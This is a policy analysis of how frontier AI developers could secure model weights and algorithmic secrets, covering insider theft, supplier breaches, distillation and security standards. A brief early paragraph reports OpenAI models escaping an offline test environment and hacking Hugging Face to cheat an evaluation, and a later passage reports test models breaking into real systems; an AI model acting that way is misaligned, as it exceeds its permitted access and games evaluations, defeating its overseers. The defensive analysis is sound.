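An earlier case did stay hidden from the public for more than a year. According to CryptoSlate's summary of a *New York Times* report, an attacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and stole details of its AI designs. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the attacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Anyone comparing developers' public records in early 2024 would have missed the theft.

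A developer's own models can also breach its defences. Four days before the Hacktron intrusion, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment that had no internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

### The insider at Google

The best-documented insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded it to his own computer.

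During these years Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded an AI company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and the software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains, and some of it concerned chip designs. The material did not consist of model weights, but such knowledge could help an outsider train its own models long after any particular model is out of date.

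A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The US Department of Justice said after the verdict that the evidence showed he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

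In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the trade-secret counts. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, who was by then appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

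If the judge's description is right, the case is more worrying for Google's security, because even a feeble attempt got two thousand pages out of the company over eleven months. An intelligence agency that recruited an engineer would presumably be better organised. The light sentence is also unlikely to deter a thief who expects to build a company on what he takes. However, Google may have tightened its controls since the copying ended in 2023. The public knows so much about the case because it went to trial, and Google says it cooperated with the authorities. Another developer could have a cleaner record only because it never noticed a similar theft.

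### Leaks that need no break-in

A member can give away the coalition's lead without any security failure by publishing a model's weights. For example, if an outsider is ten months behind the frontier and a member publishes a model that is three months behind, the outsider is certain to gain seven months at once. In the earlier example, trying to steal from the weakest member gained the outsider only 1.6 months on average, because the attempt usually failed and the model was older.

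How much of its lead the coalition loses depends on which models anyone can already download. If the best of these is four months behind the frontier, the member's release moves the outsider forward by only one month. If it is two months behind, the release gives the outsider nothing new. A coalition could therefore let its members publish weaker models while losing little of its lead, provided that equally good ones were available elsewhere. But if the freely available models come from its own members, it can keep more of its lead by asking them to delay their releases.

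The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the frontier. If the coalition halved its pace while Kimi's developer kept advancing at the coalition's former speed, the lead would be gone in six months, even with no thefts and no careless members. This calculation is only illustrative, and it assumes that outsiders would keep their pace while the leaders slowed down.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The developer sends many questions to the other model's public service, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the new model some of the original's ability without requiring access to its weights. If outsiders have been advancing partly by distilling the leaders' newest models, slower releases by the leaders would slow the outsiders down too.

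Distillation is hard to prevent because the copier does much the same thing as a paying customer. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, points out that it seems hard to defend against without making the product less useful. The model's owner can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A coalition can also protect its strongest models from distillation, though not from theft, by keeping them for internal use so that outsiders cannot query them.

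It is uncertain how close a distilled copy comes to the original. Brundage discusses R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, which some people suspected was partly distilled from OpenAI's o1. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof of this, and R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. This is weak evidence about distillation in general, because DeepSeek also did a lot of its own training and nobody knows how much either contributed. Brundage expects that some attackers will still want the actual weights, for example when they need the base model, which is the version before a developer refines it for a particular use.

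### Can developers protect weights at all?

Brundage's essay argues against people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers". They think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that attackers need to succeed only once, that AI companies depend on hardware and code from many sources, and that strict rules can drive researchers to a competitor. He also says that the security companies felt they could afford in 2025 would not stop sophisticated state attackers.

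He is optimistic about the weights specifically, because they are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Employees and customers can question a model, and even adjust it, without having a copy of the weights. A developer can therefore build a data centre that lets answers out but makes moving out anything the size of a model very slow.

Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of a large model much more than the theft of documents. For example, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief could copy it out over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits a second in under half an hour. If the developer limited outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, which gives the defenders a long time to notice it. But two thousand pages of plain text, about as much as Ding took, would get out under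 that limit in roughly a minute.

Brundage accepts this difference and suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too expensive. He is less worried about losing them because they are useful only to someone with enough chips, and governments can control chips to some extent. He aims to make stealing the weights cost much more than training an equivalent model.

A coalition that gave up on protecting its secrets could lose its lead much sooner. In the earlier example, an outsider needed twenty months to catch up with a coalition moving at half speed. If stolen methods make the outsider 50% faster, it needs only ten months, even without stealing a model. Both the Hacktron intrusion and the Ding case involved the kind of information that Brundage thinks is hardest to protect, so they do not refute his view about weights. But they suggest that good security for weights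 would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Brundage supports his view with two examples of successful security. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco or New York, and the private keys that underlie secure communication on the internet are routinely kept safe although billions of people depend on them. Neither example closely matches model weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, whereas a stolen bomb would be missing. Soviet spies did not steal an American bomb, but they did obtain the design. Private keys are a better comparison because people benefit from them without seeing them, but a key fits in a small protected device, while a frontier model runs on many chips. Brundage noted that confidential computing, which is meant to protect data inside a chip while the chip is using it, was not yet ready for models of that size.

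AI Lab Watch is more pessimistic about what companies will do, though not necessarily about what is technically possible. It objects that companies plan only for SL3 or SL4 even for powerful AI, and it expects them to abandon those plans when the security becomes expensive. Anthropic is a partial exception because it aims to stop state-level attackers, but AI Lab Watch found no plan that made this aim credible. AI Lab Watch argues that if a thief can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot prioritize safety without being overtaken. It wants companies to do the slow groundwork for SL5 now so that they can switch to it quickly, though it does not think they need SL5 yet. It also wants them to state publicly what security they would choose if they had no competitors.

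The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that companies were not on course to stop the most capable states, and that a company acting alone would lose too much speed. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of research, while AI Lab Watch wants all frontier developers to improve together. They still disagree, largely about whether companies will pay for strong security soon enough. A slowdown should make that easier, because a delay of a few months hurts a developer less when its competitors are also holding back. But safety researchers need wide access to the newest models, so strict security would use up some of the time that the coalition had gained for their work.

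### Can outsiders tell who is weakest?

The weakest member cannot be reliably identified from public evidence. OpenAI has the longest list of incidents described here, but the number of known incidents also depends on how many a developer detects and how many become public. Suppose one developer suffers two breaches a year and the public learns of 80% of them, while another suffers five and the public learns of 20%. On average, the first will have 1.6 known breaches a year and the second will have one, so the less secure developer will appear more secure.

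The incidents also involved different kinds of information. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, Hacktron reached code, and the leaks that RAND counted at Meta and Mistral were of weights but happened before 2025. A developer can be the weakest at keeping secrets and still be good at protecting weights. The evidence does not support any ranking of Meta, SpaceXAI and the smaller developers, and a lack of known break-ins should not count in their favour.

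None of the three developers claimed in its framework that it could already stop the most capable states, so the ranking may hardly matter against those attackers. Differences between members matter more against criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, whom a well-run company has a reasonable chance of stopping. A coalition would need results from comparable tests on every member to find those differences.

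## How do cloud providers and contractors add to the risk?

A coalition that tested every member's security would still miss part of the risk, because frontier developers rely on other companies for staff, software and machines. The Hacktron researchers, for example, began their break-in at OpenAI with a help forum that ran on another company's software. Some suppliers also serve several developers, so a failure at one supplier can expose all the developers it serves.

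### Who can reach a model between training and use

Many outside companies help build and run a frontier model. Some handle only data or code, while others run the machines that store its weights. Some also hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program into a system.

| Stage | Outside companies | What they can typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | Data contractors | Training data, and instructions that reveal what the developer wants the model to learn |
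| Writing software | Software suppliers, code-storage services | Code and credentials |
| Training | Cloud hosts, data-centre operators | The machines that hold the weights, code and training data |
| Testing | Outside evaluators | The model's answers, sometimes with its safeguards lowered |
| Use by customers | Cloud hosts, companies with early access, analytics firms | The weights, if they are on the host's machines; otherwise the model's answers or customer data |

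Cloud hosts have the most direct access to the weights. They rent out computers in data centres, and the weights have to be on those computers while the model trains or answers questions. Sometimes another company runs the building, and its staff can physically reach the machines.

Software suppliers add risk even though they never need to see their customers' files, because their programs run on customers' machines. If an attacker slips malicious code into an update, that code can read whatever the program can read on every machine that installs it.

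Data contractors rarely have access to the weights. They recruit people such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to write examples and grade a model's answers, so the contractors learn what a developer is trying to teach its next model. A thief would target them mainly for algorithmic secrets. RAND noted that developers often buy training data from commercial suppliers and therefore have less exclusive control over it than over the weights.

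### Which clouds host which developers

Anthropic has named many of its hosts. It describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and it trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It sells access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The trade publication Converge Digest also lists Fluidstack, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as hosts. According to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II.

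A cloud provider can sell access to a model without storing its weights, by passing customers' requests to machines elsewhere. Claude's listing in Microsoft's catalogue therefore does not prove that Microsoft's machines hold a copy of the weights.

Other developers' arrangements overlap with Anthropic's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own cloud. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft in its earlier years, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Meta has its own large data centres but also signed a $27 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

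Some hosts also compete with their tenants. Google rents machines to Anthropic and develops Gemini. SpaceX rents Anthropic the Colossus data centres and owns SpaceXAI. If host and tenant both join the coalition, weak security at the host's data centres can expose the tenant's model, however careful the tenant is. If only the tenant joins, the coalition depends on technical barriers to stop the host from copying the model stored in its data centres.

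### What breaches at suppliers have exposed

Some breaches at contractors expose little of what a coalition wants to protect. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to analyze activity on its website for programmers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. The attacker did not get passwords, payment details or the content of conversations, and OpenAI found no effect on its own systems. The main danger was that someone could use the names and email addresses to write convincing fraudulent messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, and in December it added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

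A breach at the data contractor Mercor in the spring of 2026 may have come much closer to algorithmic secrets. Mercor's customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Next Web, the attack began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised a security scanner called Trivy. This gave the group the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services and is present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

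It is much less certain what the thieves took. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer specific questions about the hackers' claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Reports that the stolen data included customers' training data and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, says the breach may have exposed how developers select and label their data. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web mentions model weights, which a data contractor would have little reason to hold.

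Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that in July, within months of the breach, Mercor still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and was in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation. Losing Meta was a real penalty, but what happened to Mercor is not much of a warning to other suppliers.

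The Mercor breach also seems to have helped a different group of outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report about a handful of people in a private online chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used that person's access and guessed the model's online location, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

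The group could use Mythos, but there is no report that it obtained the weights. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Unauthorized use is far less serious than stealing the weights, because Anthropic could still cut the group off. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, but it reportedly launched no cyberattacks with the model. Such access does, however, give outsiders a chance to distil a restricted model.

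Anthropic had given about 40 companies permission to use Mythos. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. He also thought China must already have got in, but he was guessing from how easily the chat group had. His point about the number of people with access is stronger. If, for illustration, each of 2,000 users independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 86%.

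### When several developers depend on one supplier

Mercor could endanger the methods of four developers at once because all four were its customers. An error at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, affected the same four. In May 2026 Irregular ran tests that it meant to keep off the internet, but a mistake left the test machines connected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then broke into real systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that in one test the fictional target had, by chance, the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. Nobody stole a model in these incidents, but four developers had the same kind of failure because they had hired the same supplier.

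The public learned of the common cause slowly. Irregular told the developers in late July, and they disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last. In August, an Irregular spokesperson said the cases then known at three companies were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Anyone who treated the early reports as independent failures would have underestimated the chance of several developers failing together.

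As an illustration, suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of having their model stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 23%, and the chance that all five models are stolen is only about one in three million. If the only risk is instead a common supplier with a 5% chance of a failure that exposes all five developers, the chance of any theft falls to 5%, but the chance of losing all five models rises to 5%. The developers together lose an average of one model every four years in both cases, but with the common supplier they lose either all five at once or none.

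Real developers face risks of their own as well as risks from suppliers. The last two rows of the table combine both kinds of risk, first with one supplier shared by all developers and then with a separate supplier for each.

| Source of risk (illustrative, 5% each) | At least one theft | All five robbed |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own security | 23% | 0.3 in a million |
| One shared supplier | 5% | 5% |
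| Own security and one shared supplier | 26% | 5% |
| Own security and five separate suppliers | 40% | 9 in a million |

If one stolen model is enough to end the coalition's lead, the members are better off sharing a supplier, because this lowers the chance of at least one theft from 40% to 26%. This applies best to developers that are about equally advanced.

Theft from every developer can still be worse than theft from one. A thief who robs them all is sure to get the best model, and can also combine one developer's training method with another's, so algorithmic secrets add up in a way that models do not. A breach at a data contractor that works for four developers is therefore worrying even if it exposes no weights.

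The table also uses the same failure risk for a supplier however many developers it serves. But a supplier with five frontier models is a more attractive target than a supplier with one, so attackers will probably try harder. If this raised the shared supplier's risk from 5% to 23%, the chance of at least one theft would reach 40%, the same as with separate suppliers, and the chance of losing all five models would be 23%.

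### What limits a supplier's reach

Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what a supplier's failure exposes. As an illustration, suppose the shared supplier is again the only risk and still fails 5% of the time, but each failure has only a one-in-five chance of reaching any particular developer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft falls from 5% to 3.4%, while the chance of all five models being stolen falls from 5% to 16 in a million. Barriers between customers generally reduce the chance of losing every model more than the chance of losing at least one.

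**Encryption during use.** Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A host can encrypt weights in storage and on their way between machines, but a chip normally needs unscrambled weights to compute. Someone who controls the machine could therefore read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing, which was not ready for frontier models when Brundage wrote his essay, is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware. The developer releases the key only after checking that a signed record of the machine's software matches what it expects. Even the host's administrators should then be unable to read the weights.

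The developer still has to trust the chip's maker, because a design flaw or a stolen signing key could defeat the check. Someone standing next to the machine may also learn something from its power use or timing. Confidential computing does not prevent distillation or stop a thief who logs in as one of the developer's engineers.

If a host encrypts each customer's files with a different key, a thief who steals one key can read only one customer's files. A developer can also keep its key on equipment outside the host's control, so that a thief who breaks into the host's storage finds only scrambled data. The weights are still exposed while the model is running, unless the host also uses confidential computing. The developer can still lose its own key, and if one service creates and stores everybody's keys, that service becomes a shared dependency.

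Most suppliers can do their work without a copy of the weights, through the kind of copy-resistant interface that RAND lists for SL3. This still leaves the model exposed to unauthorized use, as in the Mythos case, where the group could use the model without having its weights.

Restrictions help less with data contractors. A developer can divide its work among several contractors so that none sees the whole plan, but each still has to see the tasks it carries out. Dividing the work also increases the number of companies that could leak part of it.

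A contract can require a supplier to meet security standards, accept inspections and report breaches quickly. It works mainly through the threat of lost business or a claim for damages, and does not physically stop a thief. Even a supplier that reports a breach may take time to establish what the thief took. Mixpanel noticed an intruder on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI then said it was raising its security requirements for all suppliers.

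Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. The attackers reached Mercor through free software, whose maintainers had no obligations to Mercor's customers. A developer's threat to leave is also much more credible to a small contractor than to a large host. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within about a week of the attack. By contrast, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made multibillion-dollar commitments to cloud companies. Its agreement with SpaceX is looser, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could take its models off an insecure host's machines before the notice period ended, but it would need enough capacity elsewhere to keep serving its customers.

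### Are large clouds safer than the developers they host?

Moving a model to a large cloud could lower the risk of theft, even though it adds a supplier, because the cloud may protect the model better than its developer could. Cloud companies can spread the cost of guards, special hardware and security staff over many customers, and the largest have spent many years defending themselves against state hackers. A young AI company would find this hard to match.

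A 2023 intrusion at Microsoft is a reason not to take cloud providers' security for granted. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that prove a user's identity. A second flaw let the key open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

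The thieves were after email, not AI models, but the case shows that one stolen key can open many customers' accounts when a host does not keep them properly separate. Microsoft did not notice the theft. The State Department discovered it using detailed activity logs that it had paid extra for and that the British victims did not have. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

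The board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked and that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Security therefore varied a good deal among the largest hosts in 2023, and a coalition would have to examine each host instead of trusting it for its size. Microsoft may have improved since then, so the case is weak evidence about which host is safest in 2026.

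Even an excellent host removes only some of the risk. It can protect the buildings, machines and network, but the developer's employees can still lose control of their accounts, which is how Hacktron reached OpenAI's code. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's own staff and software create a 5% risk of theft each year wherever it keeps its model. Its own data centre would add a separate 4% risk, and a large cloud only 1%. The total would be about 9% with the data centre and 6% with one cloud. Copies on five such clouds would raise the total to nearly 10%, slightly more than with the data centre.

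Developers still have good commercial reasons to use several hosts. Anthropic says running Claude on a variety of hardware gives customers better performance and greater resilience. These benefits matter most for models sold to the public. A developer could keep its strongest unreleased models with only one or two hosts, because its own staff probably need much less capacity than its paying customers do.

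## What common security standard could the developers adopt?

A coalition could draw on existing material for its security baseline, the minimum protections that every member must meet. By December 2026, this material included a detailed technical draft, advice from the industry's association, legal duties in California and the European Union, and several proposals for a US federal law. However, the laws are vague about security, and the technical draft is not binding.

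### Existing standards, laws and proposals

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out the most demanding requirements. The task force is a non-profit project that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but they and their companies do not necessarily endorse all of it.

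The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024) is much less demanding. Its advice includes encrypting stored weights, giving staff no more access than they need, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. The Forum says these recommendations may not suit every firm. Its *Publications* page lists briefs added in 2026 on distillation, incident reporting and the security of AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum would be a natural place for developers to negotiate a baseline.

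Two sets of legal duties already apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop and protect their models accordingly.

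Several proposals for a US federal law appeared in the summer of 2026. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI. The same month, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed legal duties for developers, including a security programme that covers model weights, training systems and partners' access. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte put forward the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines published safety frameworks with outside audits.

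| Standard or proposal | Who is covered | Attackers | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Developers that adopt it, for models they select | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, including through insiders | The developer's own security chief or site manager approves its buildings | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum's advice | Companies that choose to follow it | Outsiders and insiders, at no stated level | Auditors, if the company hires them | No penalty |
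| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, normally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | The developer's own list, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Outsiders and insiders, at no stated level | The state attorney general enforces it, with no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
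| Anthropic's proposal | Developers with a model trained with over 10²⁵ operations and either over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Outsiders and insiders, "scaled to the consequences of compromise" | A government agency, which can demand detailed documents | Fines that rise with revenue, mainly for failing to test, publish or report |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers with a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | No stated level | A yearly independent audit, plus government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

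Only the SL5 draft specifies the level of attacker that developers must defend against. A developer with a weak security programme can comply with SB 53 as long as it publishes an honest description of the programme and follows it. The FRONTIER Act would initially work the same way, but it would also give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including their cybersecurity provisions. Officials could then require SL3 or SL4 for particular models. If the bill became law, those regulations would probably matter more to a coalition's security than the bill's own text.

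The rules also differ on whether and how quickly a developer must report a theft. SB 53 treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code gives signatories about five days to report one. Anthropic proposes 15 days, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours and would count any unauthorised access to the weights. The incident definitions in both American proposals name only weights, so they would not have covered Linwei Ding's copying of Google's documents or the Hacktron intrusion into OpenAI's code. A coalition that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets would have to add them to the definition.

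Penalties are a weak point of Anthropic's plan. It would require developers to run penetration tests and tell the government the categories of findings and the progress of repairs, which is more than SB 53 requires. But its proposed fines are for false statements and for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents, not for poor defences. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to penalising poor defences, because it would require developers to comply with their own published frameworks and allow fines for each day they did not.

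Both proposals use computing power to decide which models they cover, which could leave out a dangerous one. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. A developer with unusually efficient methods could then have a model worth stealing and no duty to protect it. A coalition can avoid this by testing what its members' models can do.

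Federal guidance has so far filled few of these gaps. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, examines threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described US policy as still self-regulatory after the White House Accord in September. The states' record suggests that strict rules will be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's survey of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills failed and that those that passed mostly matched what companies already did.

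### How a coalition's own standard would work

The members would first sort what they own by how much an outsider would gain from it. Algorithmic secrets, which RAND's levels do not cover, need requirements of their own. An illustrative version might look like this:

| What the member holds | Minimum protection |
|---|---|
| Weights of models that can do much of the work of AI research | SL4, rising to SL5 once it is achievable |
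| Weights of other models near the frontier | SL3, plus hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Algorithmic secrets | Access by project, complete logs, no copying to personal accounts or devices |
| Weights no better than those anyone can download | Ordinary commercial security |

Developers also need to sort staff by how sensitive their roles are. Thiergart and colleagues use five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough to stop a leading state without the government's help.

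The standard would also have to cover suppliers. Under the draft, a developer should list its suppliers, rank them by how much damage each could do, assess them continuously and pass its requirements down to their subcontractors. Anthropic wants outside evaluators and anyone else with privileged access to a model to protect it in proportion to the harm they could enable. Developers could impose these duties more easily together. Five developers that use the same cloud host could commission one thorough assessment instead of five superficial ones, and a large host is more likely to accept demands from all of them than from one.

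Existing data-centre certificates would not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that training moves huge amounts of data between machines inside the building, where the usual checks at the boundary offer little protection. It also warns that an attacker who controls the systems that start, update and schedule the machines may be able to spread across a whole cluster. A coalition would need to name these management systems in its requirements.

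Members need time to comply, but the standard should be in place before the models it is meant to protect arrive. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some far behind. This was an informal judgment and is now old. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security + Technology, considered it likely that, on the default path, AI would automate AI research before anyone reached SL5. Chip features take years to design, and signing an agreement would not speed that up. A sensible timetable would set early dates for account security and access controls, and later ones for buildings and hardware.

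A member should not be allowed to train, hold or receive models above a set capability limit until it meets the security standard. This rule gives members a stronger incentive than a distant deadline, because a member that delays its security work also delays its own next model. A member that hasn't yet met the standard would have to stop training at some margin below the limit, since nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly.

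If a model turned out to be more capable than expected, its developer could move the weights to a facility that did qualify. The think tank IFP wants the US government to build a cluster at SL4 or SL5 that could take in highly sensitive weights from industry. A partial precedent is the unpublished, voluntary arrangement for government review that leading developers accepted in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

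### Four controls and what they cost researchers

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest improvement. Thiergart noted in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. Suppose every place that stores a copy adds an independent 1% chance of theft each year. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with twenty places and 3% with three. The drawback is that researchers have to queue for the machines in those three places. The SL5 draft goes further and keeps each "weight enclave", the isolated network where machines can read the weights, inside a single building. It forbids direct connections between enclaves in different buildings, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and the task force has asked for ideas on how to avoid that.

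A hardware limit on outgoing data also restricts the model's useful output. Under the earlier illustrative limit of ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy a two-terabyte model. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second produces about 17 megabytes of text a day, so the limit allows the full output of about 580 agents. Raising the limit tenfold would allow 5,800 agents but let a thief copy the model in 20 days.

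Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around this trade-off, such as keeping the agents' long written reasoning inside the enclave and letting out only the results. If results make up a tenth of the text, the original limit is enough for 5,800 agents. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need.

Two-person approval is meant to stop dishonest insiders. Suppose that 100 employees can copy a model and that each independently has a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 63%. If the company divides them at random into 50 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair must approve every copy, the chance that both members of any pair are dishonest is only 0.5%. If employees can choose who approves their requests, however, any two dishonest employees can work together, and the chance that there are at least two is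 26%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the way approvers are chosen matters as much as the requirement for a second approval. The SL5 draft builds on US government guidance that suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder.

Approval adds little work when people rarely need to move weights. It adds far more if every experiment requires it, and tired approvers may start approving everything. A coalition should therefore require it only for copying weights, changing the limits on outgoing data and using the encryption keys.

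Isolated hardware slows research the most. In the SL5 draft, the whole network for developing the most sensitive models has no connection to the outside world. Enclaves inside it run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. If a small change normally takes an hour to try and review adds three hours, a researcher can try two changes in an eight-hour day instead of eight. To reduce the delay, the draft allows AI-written experiments to run without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves.

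Safety research benefits less from that exception, because studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights and so has to happen inside the enclave. A coalition should therefore try to review safety researchers' code quickly. Thiergart also warned in the talk that the extreme separation of information used in US government security programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that government clearances take too long.

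The chips are not ready either. According to the SL5 draft, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. If a coalition required full SL5 hardware in 2026, its members could not buy it.

### One minimum for all, or tiers?

A single minimum standard is easy to understand and avoids arguments about how capable each member's model is. But a standard strict enough for the leaders would make laggards spend a great deal protecting models that few thieves want, and one that laggards can afford is probably too weak for the leaders.

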